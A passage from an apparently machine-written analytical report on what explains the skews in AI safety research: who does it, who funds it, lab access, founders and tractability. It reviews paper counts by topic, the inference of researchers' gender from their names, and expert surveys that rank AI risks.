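# What explains the skews in AI safety research: who does it, who funds it, access to AI labs, or early thinkers?

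## The question and the competing explanations

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, whether through misuse or through failures of the systems themselves. Most of the work falls on a few topics. Most of the researchers are men, and American institutions publish more of the work than those of any other country. The range of research may be narrow because the group of people doing it is narrow. It could also be narrow because of the priorities of grantmakers, reliance on the companies that build the most capable AI, or the lasting influence of the field's first thinkers, or because some problems are easier to make progress on than others.

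In this report, a *skew* is a difference between the share of research a topic gets and the share it would get under a stated benchmark, for instance if effort followed expert assessments of risk. *Composition* means who the researchers are by gender, race, country and class. It doesn't include their training in a discipline such as physics or law, since a field could change one without changing the other.

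### What the field studies, and where

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into three categories. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks arise from wide adoption and include disruption of the labour market and erosion of people's ability to make up their own minds. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered.

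That omission follows an old boundary between AI safety and AI ethics. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes them as two camps that took shape from the mid-2010s. AI safety began with the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and with fears that very capable AI might threaten human existence. AI ethics grew out of visible harms from systems already in use, such as unfair decisions. Where one draws the line between them affects which topics and which researchers count as part of AI safety.

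Six topics matter most for the question, and their definitions largely follow Bengio and colleagues:

- Interpretability is the attempt to understand a model's inner workings, including why it produced a particular output.
- Alignment training adjusts a model so that its behaviour fits human intentions, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.
- Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, or for ways to misuse it.
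- Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping a novice to make a weapon.
- Multi-agent safety concerns what goes wrong when several AI systems interact, whether they collude or fail to coordinate.
- Governance research deals with the laws, standards and institutions that constrain the developers and users of AI.

The list changes with the technology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its priorities include adversarial testing of groups of AI agents. It also has a separate main area for "societal resilience", which means preparing society for failures that prevention doesn't stop.

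Four kinds of institution do AI safety research. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have their own safety teams. The others are university groups, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates models. An *independent researcher* is someone outside both labs and universities, usually at a nonprofit or on a grant. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an online forum, estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The technical estimate includes 50 at the AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 31 at METR and 30 at Google DeepMind.

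That estimate is based on organisations found through web searches and an AI research tool, with their sizes judged from their websites. One academic objected in the comments that this misses people who work on safety for employers that do not call themselves safety organisations, and that many Chinese groups were absent. The academic also put the technical staff of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at about 18, compared with 10 on the list. The total is best read as a rough count of people at self-described safety organisations.

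### Who does the research

In spring 2024 AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that 84% of the sample were male and that men outnumbered women by about nine to one. (Some respondents must have given neither answer, since 84% men and 16% women would be a ratio of only about five to one.) Most were under 30. AE Studio recruited virtually all of them through a post on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, and gave $40 to safety organisations for each eligible response. This method reaches forum readers who care enough to fill in a survey, and probably misses many academics who work on related problems but have never visited the site.

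Newer figures come from MATS, a research fellowship that places newcomers with experienced mentors. In its reply to the AE Studio survey, MATS reported 4.6 men per woman among applicants to its winter 2023–24 programme, 4 among fellows and 12 among mentors. The ratio among applicants fell to 2.6 for summer 2024 and was close to 2 by summer 2026. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* lists 918 men, 430 women and 25 non-binary people who completed an application that year and gave their gender. Women made up 31% of them, up from 24% three cohorts earlier. About 8% of the men and 7% of the women met the mentors' standard, a gap well within the margin of error. Applicants are not yet researchers, and the mentors of 2023–24 were far more male than today's applicants. Figures on race are harder to use because the groups are small and many answers are missing.

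A ratio of nine men to one woman is not unusual for AI research. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers in general, 85% of those who answered the question on gender were men and 10% were women. *Bridging the Divide* (2025) reports that women make up about 22% of AI professionals worldwide, a broader group than researchers. AI safety may simply have inherited its gender ratio from the field it recruits from. If so, gender cannot explain how safety research differs from other AI research, though it might still explain why both neglect the same things.

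The largest comparisons of AI safety research by country count papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, finds that 21% of AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had at least one author at an American organisation. The share was 12% for China, 5% for Germany, and 4% each for the United Kingdom and India. Among highly cited articles, the American share was 30% and the Chinese share was 16%.

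These shares are rough estimates. ETO identified articles with a machine-learning classifier that used a very broad definition of safety. The data cover only articles with English titles and abstracts, which excludes work published only in Chinese, and some articles lack information on where the authors work. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an earlier ETO release, attributed 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 to the United States, or roughly 13,500. The later US count is lower, at 11,829, even though its period ends a year later and the field is growing fast. The drop suggests a change in the data or the classifier more than a change in who does the research.

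The choice of sample matters at least as much. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers, found mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Of these, 47% worked in North America, 44% in Europe and 9% in the rest of the world, whereas China alone accounts for more than 9% of ETO's articles. In the same survey, 71% worked in academia and 7.5% in industry. A forum post, a conference list and a database of papers each cover a different group of researchers, so a claim about "AI safety researchers" that is true of one group may not be true of the others.

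### Five explanations

According to the composition account, people notice the problems that their own experiences and values draw their attention to, so researchers with similar backgrounds and values overlook problems that others would see. If so, recruiting researchers from other backgrounds would widen the range of topics.

*Funder strategy* is a grantmaker's choice of which topics and people to fund. If a few grantmakers supply much of the money, their judgement about what is promising can become the field's agenda, whoever the researchers are.

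*Lab dependence* is reliance on frontier labs for jobs, model access, computing power, data or collaborators. Researchers who need these things have reason to pick topics the labs find useful and avoid those the labs would find awkward.

A *founder effect* is the lasting influence of a field's first thinkers on what later researchers study. Newcomers learn the subject from early texts and from people who learned it the same way, so a problem the founders passed over can remain little studied even if nobody argued against studying it.

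*Tractability* is how much progress a given amount of work on a problem is likely to bring. On this account, researchers choose topics where they can get results, and a skew towards those topics may be sensible.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and critics of the field often combine several. Bo and colleagues cite scholars who blame AI safety's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism for a uniformity of outlook that excludes outsiders. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, longtermism is the view that the far future matters greatly to what we should do now, and rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. The scholars' complaint is about both the founders' influence and the make-up of the field. The two need not go together, since a group could be mixed in gender and nationality and still think alike.

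### Why the explanations are hard to separate

The suspected causes have acted on one another. Broadly, early thinkers advised funders, funders paid for training programmes, the programmes selected people, and the labs hired some of those people. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), the field's largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million for OpenAI as part of an arrangement in which Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. In the same year it recommended $3.75 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the early AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The second grant is weak evidence that the funder deferred to early thinkers, because it followed a smaller 2016 grant that the funder had made despite strong reservations about the institute's research agenda.

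Ryan Kidd of MATS describes the fellowship as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" and says that 80% of those who took part before 2025 now work on AI safety. MATS tells prospective applicants that its mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to an analysis by MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, some 600 reached the final stage and about 120 received offers. In the final stage, each mentor's group, or "stream", ranked its own applicants, so the mentors' topics largely determined what the new fellows would work on. A reference from an AI safety organisation predicted success in the selection better than any other type of reference.

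The chain makes it easy to misread a correlation, because one factor can influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. Such a factor is called a *confounder*, and it can create a false link between the two. Suppose a grantmaker decides that interpretability is promising and pays for fellowships in it. The mentors want people who are good at mathematics, and most of the applicants with that training are men. (MATS did find that selection for interpretability streams gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skills, while selection for streams on AI control and oversight gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills.) A later survey then finds that men work on interpretability more often than women do. The grantmaker's decision could produce this result even if men had no greater preference for interpretability, because it brought in both the men and the topic.

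If the question is instead whether funders influence topics, the people recruited by the fellowships are a *mediator*, a step through which the money had its effect. An analyst who compares only researchers of the same gender and training, hoping to make the comparison fair, removes that part of the funders' influence and will tend to underestimate how much funders matter. Composition is thus the suspected cause in one analysis and a mediator in the other. No statistical routine can determine which role it plays, so the analyst needs to know what led to what.

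Some effects in this chain also feed back into their causes. Lab researchers mentor the next group of fellows, so the labs help choose the people they may later hire. Topics that produce quick results attract mentors and money, which produce more results. After a few years, it is hard to tell whether a topic is ahead because it is more tractable or because it received more funding early on.

A *natural experiment* is an event that changes one suspected cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, a large donor might go bankrupt after losses in an unconnected business. The grants would stop, but the researchers, the founding texts and the difficulty of the problems would stay the same, so a shift in topics soon afterwards would suggest that funding caused it. If a donor instead withdrew because interpretability seemed to have stalled, a shift would be much weaker evidence, since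 the stall could have driven researchers away without any change in funding.

### Individual choice and the field as a whole

Discussions of who does AI safety research often conflate two questions: whether different people choose different topics, and whether a different mix of people would change what the whole field studies. Even if different people do choose different topics, changing the mix might not change what the field studies overall.

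There is some evidence on individual choice. Among 719 applicants to two programmes in 2024 and early 2025, MATS found that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's internal computations in detail, leaned most towards men. Governance leaned most towards women, and research on cooperation between AI systems also leaned towards women, but less strongly. MATS suggested that training might be the reason, since men predominate in software engineering and physics and women in the humanities. If so, the differences come from people's disciplines, and gender is only correlated with them. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) found a similar pattern in language technology, where women were 40% of the researchers working on bias, 30% on fairness and 20% on sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of opinion in text. Berg and colleagues also found that women in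 alignment research were more likely than men to want a more multidisciplinary field, but with nine men to every woman, a sample of 125 contains only about a dozen women.

How much such differences matter for the field is partly arithmetic. Let *w* be the share of women among researchers, *a* the share of women who choose a given topic, and *b* the share of men who do. The topic's share of the field is then

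*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*.

In a hypothetical field, 20% of women and 40% of men choose interpretability. Raising the share of women from 10% to 50% would lower the share of researchers who choose interpretability from 38% to 30%. That is a drop of only eight percentage points, even though men in this example are twice as likely as women to choose the topic and the share of women grows fivefold.

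Even that figure holds only if everyone works on what they would choose. If funders and mentors offer a fixed number of places in interpretability, and enough qualified people want them, a new mix of applicants changes who fills the places but not the topic's share. The effect could also be larger than the formula allows, because newcomers may found research groups, referee papers and persuade colleagues, and so change what existing researchers study. The women who would join a more mixed field may also want different things from those who joined when it was nine-tenths male. Surveys of preferences cannot settle any of this. Researchers would need to compare the field's topics before and after a new group arrives, with some way of telling what would have happened without them.

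## How research topics are counted, and what the counts show

Any test of the five explanations needs a measure of what the field studies. Analysts usually use bibliometrics, or statistics on publications. They collect a set of papers, label each one by topic and calculate each topic's share. Every step involves a choice, so two careful counts of the same field can give quite different results.

### From papers to percentages

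To count research topics, an analyst first chooses a corpus, the set of papers to label. Analysts commonly use conference proceedings, because machine-learning researchers publish much of their main work at conferences and the proceedings form a complete, refereed list. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, left out preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review, partly because the same work often reappears at a conference and would be counted twice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point out that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that much of its latest work comes out as preprints and blog posts. They therefore added papers from 35 safety labs and individual researchers to a peer-reviewed core. Their corpus contains work that the proceedings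 lack, but it depends on which 35 labs and researchers they chose.

The analyst must also decide what counts as safety. ETO defines safety research broadly, as work that helps AI systems do their job in real use with few harmful side effects. This includes research on unwanted bias, robustness and explainability, but not most research on privacy. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) define it narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They based this definition on frontier labs' safety frameworks and the field's own research agendas. ETO found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 in a database of journals, conferences and preprints. Silva and Oduro found 2,182 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences.

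Keywords are the simplest way to sort papers, but they work poorly on their own. "Alignment" can refer to human values or to lining up two images, and "bias" can be social or statistical. Roytburg and Miller tested 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords on 225 hand-labelled papers. The safety list matched 91% of the safety papers, but also 41% of the papers that weren't about safety. For the ethics list, the false-positive rate was 56%. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to recheck every paper that matched a keyword. This removed nearly half of them, leaving 6,442 of 11,831.

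Clustering groups papers without needing a list of topics in advance. CSET, a Georgetown research centre that maintains its database of articles jointly with ETO, grouped papers by who cites whom. It then looked for groups that dealt with robustness, interpretability or reward learning, in which a system learns what people want instead of following a written goal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to group papers with similar wording, then assigned categories by hand. Clusters reflect how researchers actually write and cite, but somebody still has to decide what each cluster is about. Clusters can also shift as new papers arrive, which makes it harder to measure change over time.

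Both large 2026 counts instead gave a language model the title and abstract of every paper, along with written definitions. A model can handle ambiguous words and read tens of thousands of abstracts for little money. It applies whatever definitions it is given, so most of the judgement goes into writing them.

According to ETO's *Documentation*, 73% of the papers its classifier labelled "safety" were about safety (its precision), and it labelled 80% of the actual safety papers (its recall). When two people independently applied ETO's definition to the same 256 articles, they agreed on only 75% of them, so much of the error probably comes from the unclear boundaries of "safety research" rather than from the software. ETO also drew its test articles partly from conferences and workshops likely to contain safety research. Such papers are rarer in AI research at large, so false positives probably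 make up a bigger share of what the classifier flags there.

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much commoner than the other. Two people who each call nearly everything "not safety" will agree nearly always, whatever they understand by safety. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *p* be the agreement observed and *c* the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each labeller uses each label. Then

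κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

### Two counts from 2026

A public dataset covers every paper accepted at three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the 55,794 papers into four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explainability, and general work on capabilities. It labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety and gave each of those one of 17 topics. The compilers published their rubric and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can dispute a label, but they did not report an error rate with the results.

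Silva and Oduro collected 69,344 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 and analysed the 69,290 that had a usable abstract. Their ten venues were the same three machine learning conferences, a fourth called AAAI, three venues in language technology and three in AI ethics. They used a newer DeepSeek model to screen the papers and kept doubtful cases, which left 3,172 candidate safety papers. A second reading removed those in which safety was only a side note, leaving 2,182.

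They tested the labels by having Gemma 4, a model from a different family, label a sample. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics (κ = 0.89) and 85% of the time on its broad topic group (κ = 0.83). They also agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, but there kappa was only 0.46. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is about 12% when there are many topic groups to choose from but about 72% on a yes-or-no question that both models usually answer yes. The topic shares are therefore more reliable than the total number of safety papers.

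One author then reviewed 131 disagreements between the models and agreed with the study's own labels in 96 of them. This gives the labels some support, but nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, and two language models may well make the same mistake.

The table gives each topic's share of safety papers, with the number of papers in brackets.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten venues, 2020–2025 |
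|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28.2% (657) | 34.9% (761) |
| Alignment training | 19.6% (457) | 18.2% (398) |
| Red-teaming | 12.3% (286) | 19.3% (422) |
| Adversarial robustness | 12.8% (298) | 5.8% (127) |
| Safeguards | 8.5% (199) | 5.7% (124) |
| Scalable oversight | 7.0% (164) | 5.2% (113) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such category | 4.2% (91) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2.4% (55) | 0.5% (11) |
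| Monitoring | 2.3% (53) | 0.8% (18) |
| Multi-agent safety | 1.9% (45) | 0.9% (19) |
| Scheming and deception | 1.5% (34) | 0.6% (14) |
| Agent foundations | 1.2% (27) | 1.7% (37) |
| Policy and governance | 1.1% (26) | 1.0% (21) |
| Control | 0.4% (9) | 0.1% (2) |
| Biorisk | 0.1% (3) | under 0.1% (1) |
| All others | 0.6% (15) | 1.1% (23) |

Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. Safeguards are filters and similar protections around a model. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents. Control covers measures that should prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it.

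The two counts agree closely on how much safety research there is. Safety made up 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023 in both counts. In 2025 its share was 6.1% at the three conferences and 6.4% at the ten venues. This agreement shows that the procedure gives stable results, but not that the labels are right, because the two counts used models from the same family and much the same four classes, and had 17 topics in common.

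The topic shares differ partly because the counts cover different years. Of the 2,328 papers at the three conferences, 999 date from 2026, a year that Silva and Oduro do not cover. In their data, interpretability and monitoring together fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, as researchers turned to attacking and constraining language models. This decline helps explain why interpretability has a smaller share in the conference count, which runs a year longer. Scheming, monitoring and dangerous-capability evaluations were almost absent from the three conferences in the early years, so the extra year also helps explain their larger shares.

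The larger corpus also includes language-technology conferences, which may account for some of its red-teaming, much of which consists of attacks on language models. But the biggest discrepancy seems to come from how the categories are defined. The shares for red-teaming and adversarial robustness each differ widely between the two columns, but their sum is 25.1% in one and 25.2% in the other. The models apparently classified about the same proportion of work as being about attacks, but divided it differently between the two categories.

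The counts conflict for the early years. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, but in Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and monitoring made up more than half of safety papers in 2020. Silva and Oduro classify robustness work on narrow image-recognition models as reliability rather than safety, but they count interpretability as safety even when the work is on toy models. In a year with only 34 safety papers, such rules can change which topic ranks first.

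Silva and Oduro find that interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of safety papers. At the three conferences, the same topics account for 60%. Including adversarial robustness, which avoids the dispute over its boundary, raises the shares to 78% and 73%. With or without it, research is heavily concentrated in these topics in both counts, although they cover different years and venues. The small shares differ more in relative terms. The share for dangerous-capability evaluations is nearly five times as large in one count as in the other. Part of that gap may arise because Silva and Oduro have a separate category for evaluations of general harm and trustworthiness, while the other count does not.

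They also note that control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk add up to only 28 papers, or 1.3%, and conclude that the field produces little research on the catastrophic risks used to make its public case. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the number suggests, because each paper is counted under one main topic, and most of the topics are methods while only a few are risks. A paper that attacks a model to see whether it will help someone make a pathogen could easily be counted under red-teaming, so the count of one biorisk paper is a minimum. Concern about catastrophic risk may also motivate much of the interpretability work, but the categories don't record motives.

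Their figures on evidence do not depend on the topic labels. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers draw on studies of people. About 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Within safety, that share ranges from 2% for interpretability to 22% for red-teaming and 46% for auditing and third-party evaluation, though the last topic has only 13 papers.

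### Where safety ends and ethics begins

Roytburg and Miller use a broader definition and get a different picture of the field. They filtered 102,329 papers from twelve venues and found 2,874 with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 with both, so safety and ethics are about equal in size. Silva and Oduro cover most of the same venues but count almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the whole period. In their count, safety papers outnumber ethics papers only in 2025.

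To find the source of the disagreement, Silva and Oduro compared how the two studies classified the papers that appear in both. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro classed 27% as safety, 31% as reliability (work on making models dependable), 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. The two teams agreed on ethics papers 81% of the time, so their disagreement seems to be mainly about what counts as safety.

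The boundary between safety and ethics separates people as well as topics. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among authors with at least two papers and found that 83% of links joined authors in the same category. Chains of at most five links connected 17% of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% if the labels were randomly shuffled. An analyst who moves bias research into or out of "safety" therefore changes who counts as a safety researcher as well as which topics count, and could create a correlation between the two without noticing.

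This affects Silva and Oduro's most striking result. Of their 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a method for interpreting image generators and applies it to bias, and one draws on Indigenous thought to make an argument about the control of very capable AI. None of the 8 names Black communities. But Silva and Oduro classify work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. As they acknowledge, their finding that research on race belongs to ethics is partly a result of these definitions.

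They offer three measures that are meant to avoid the problem:

- **Any mention of race in safety papers.** This is the figure of 8. It escapes the problem only in part, since a paper mainly about racial bias in a chatbot would normally have left the safety class before anyone looked for mentions of race in it.
- **Vocabulary.** Among all 254 papers that focus on race, whichever class they fell into, 3 describe the racial harm in terms of safety or of both fields, and 245 in terms of ethics. This does not depend on the class label. It does depend on a model's reading of the abstract, and though the two models agreed on 96% of cases, nearly all the cases were alike and kappa was 0.46.
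- **Place of publication.** The three ethics venues publish 2.5% of the corpus and 55% of the race-focused papers. The four machine-learning venues publish 76.5% of the corpus and 12% of those papers. Nobody's definition of safety enters into this.

Place of publication is the firmest of the three, but it doesn't show why work appears where it does. Authors may prefer an audience that knows the subject, or reviewers elsewhere may reject their work. The vocabulary result is more telling for several papers that found that toxicity filters and alignment training, both tools for making models safer, harm speakers of African American English. Those papers also describe the harm as a matter of ethics.

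The count covered only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper that breaks down its results by race only in the body. The finding is best read as being about what safety researchers present as their subject.

### What papers leave out

Conference proceedings show the safety work done across machine-learning research, which differs somewhat from the work of people who consider themselves AI safety researchers. Only about a quarter of the safety papers at the three conferences had a detectable link to an established safety organisation or funder.

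The gap is clearest for control, which has 9 papers in one count and 2 in the other, even though it is prominent enough for MATS to run streams of fellows on it. Researchers on such topics often publish on forums, on their organisation's website or as preprints, and a count of proceedings leaves all of that out. Dangerous-capability evaluations are also undercounted, because the labs, government institutes and nonprofits like METR that carry them out tend to publish reports. Researchers who study biological weapons also have reason to keep results private, because the details could help an attacker.

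Including informal sources such as blog posts makes a count more complete, but it still misses some work. Arb Research compiles a review of AI safety agendas from papers and blog posts. It uses only public information and concedes that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". This leaves out internal work at frontier labs unless somebody publishes it. If labs are more willing to publish on some topics than others, differences in publication policy will look like differences in research priorities in a count of papers.

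Papers also differ in how much work they take. Suppose one topic produces 100 papers a year, each taking three person-months, and another produces 10 papers, each taking 30. The first has 91% of the papers, but both topics take 300 person-months of work. This difference could distort a comparison between interpretability and, for example, evaluations that need laboratory staff or months of access to an unreleased model. Counting people or money instead would help, but those figures are scarcer and rougher by topic than paper counts.

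Corpora that include such work have their own problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked a language model to score how far each of their papers engaged with the other field and how far it integrated the two, then scored a subset themselves. Agreement between their scores and the model's gave kappas of 0.48 and 0.38. These rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where persuaded, so the higher figures do not measure independent agreement. Their finding that 95% of papers hardly engage with the other field probably still holds, because the split is so lopsided, but finer distinctions are less certain.

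### Guessing who the authors are

Testing whether the makeup of a research field affects which topics it studies requires data about its researchers. Papers rarely state their authors' gender or ethnicity, so large studies usually infer them from names.

*Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three commercial tools on 11,999 marathon runners who had reported their own gender. Without nationality data, the tools erred on 5% to 9% of runners. The error rate was at most 2.4% for Europeans, but between 23% and 28% for Chinese runners. Many Chinese given names are used for both sexes, and names written with different characters can look identical in the Latin alphabet. One tool also mistook women for men more often than the reverse (12% against 5%).

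Such errors distort results more in a field with few women than in a sample that is half female, like the marathon sample. Suppose 200 of 1,000 authors are women, and a tool mislabels 5% of the women and 5% of the men. It will label 230 people as women, and 40 of them, or 17%, will be men. With an error rate of 25%, it will label 350 people as women, and 200 of them will be men. Any real difference in the topics that men and women choose would then appear only about a third as large as it is.

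A common precaution is to accept only confident guesses. For the best of the three tools, Sebo and colleagues found that a 90% confidence threshold cut wrong labels from 4.8% to 1.1% of the names that received one. But the threshold left so many names unlabelled that the share of people either mislabelled or unlabelled rose to 22%. The people left out also come disproportionately from some Asian countries. In *Inferring gender from first names*, which compared tools on cancer-trial authors, 46% of those whose gender remained undetermined had an affiliation in South Korea, China, Singapore or Taiwan, against 3% of the others. *Researcher population pyramids*, a study of scientists' careers across countries, dropped Bangladesh, China, India and South Korea because the guesses were too unreliable. Dropping the same countries from a study of AI safety would remove the second-largest national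 group of authors in ETO's data. And if Chinese and American researchers favour different topics, errors concentrated among Chinese names could create an apparent gender difference between topics, or hide a real one.

Inferring race is even harder. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* found that, for authors in the United States, applying a confidence threshold undercounts Black authors and using given names from mortgage data overcounts White authors. An analyst relying on such methods could conclude that a topic has almost no Black researchers when the tool had failed to recognise them. Racial categories also differ outside the United States. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* treats its name-based labels as suitable for describing whole communities, but warns that they do not establish anyone's self-identified ethnicity,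 legal nationality or gender identity. Names also do not reliably indicate class, which is another part of composition.

Asking people directly avoids these errors, and MATS does this with its applicants. But the answers cover only applicants who choose to respond, and a researcher would still have to link each person's answers to what they later published.

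## Comparing research effort with expert assessments of risk

Interpretability is the largest topic in both paper counts, but calling that a skew requires a benchmark for what its share should be. Equal shares are a poor benchmark because they depend on how many topics the analyst divides the field into. Each topic's share would be about 6% with 17 topics and 12.5% with eight.

Risk is a more sensible benchmark. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact, then spend effort on each in proportion to the expected harm. Applying this to AI research requires numerical estimates of the risks. Two surveys come closest to providing them, one on how bad each risk might be and one on which research would help most.

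### How bad experts think each risk is

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately and anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three such rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. The study's 24 risks, which range from unfair discrimination to failures among interacting AI systems, come from an MIT database that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

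For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was by 2030. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* gives the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. Two of them show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
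| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The other eight include privacy and democratic norms, for which "catastrophic" means outcomes such as a total surveillance state or authoritarian lock-in. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts used the highest level that applied. Mean severity is the average level, weighted by probability. A risk with 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic scores 2.55.

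These are the five risks with the highest mean severity if organisations and governments take no new precautions against AI risks:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Experts in that area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
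| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

Competitive dynamics means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Power centralization means that whoever owns powerful AI gains a growing share of wealth and influence.

The order of the five means little because their mean scores lie within 0.05 of each other on a five-point scale and the intervals overlap heavily. Misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that conflict with people's, is not among the five, even though experts gave it roughly a 17% chance of catastrophe, more than they gave false information. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. When they assumed cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralization,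 and inequality and unemployment.

The scale also has to treat very different harms as equivalent. It puts authoritarian lock-in at the same level as one million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million. Two experts who agree about what will happen could score the same risk quite differently if one thinks mainly about money and the other mainly about deaths.

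### Who the experts were

The panel was 68% male and 26% female, so it was more mixed than most samples of safety researchers. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe, 8% in Asia and 1% in Africa. Universities employed 45% of those who named a type of employer, and frontier labs employed nine people, or 4%. To qualify, experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's suggestion, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks, which probably favoured people who were already worried.

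If the composition account is right, experts from different backgrounds should rate the risks differently. The study could have tested this, but Saeri and colleagues report ratings only for the panel as a whole, not by gender, region or employer. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online tool for exploring the results, sorts them by risk, severity and scenario. The team says all its data are public. But a breakdown would need files that link each expert's ratings to that expert's background, and the team has a reason to leave those links out because it promised to de-identify answers and report them only in aggregate.

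Even with linked files, an analyst could detect only large differences between groups in the panel. Power centralization had 80 raters, about 21 of them women if the share matched the whole panel's 26%. Judging from the width of the interval in the table, men's and women's average ratings would have to differ by about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, and the overall average was only 18%. The nine lab employees, each of whom rated only some of the risks, are too few to compare with any other group. Any such comparison should use the first-round ratings, which the experts gave before they read each other's reasons and moved closer together.

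### Which research specialists would fund

A severe risk is not necessarily one that research can reduce. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk was. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, did, though about research areas instead of risks. Working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they listed 105 areas of technical research and asked specialists how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5:

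- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

They multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. The top five areas were as follows, with the number of raters in brackets:

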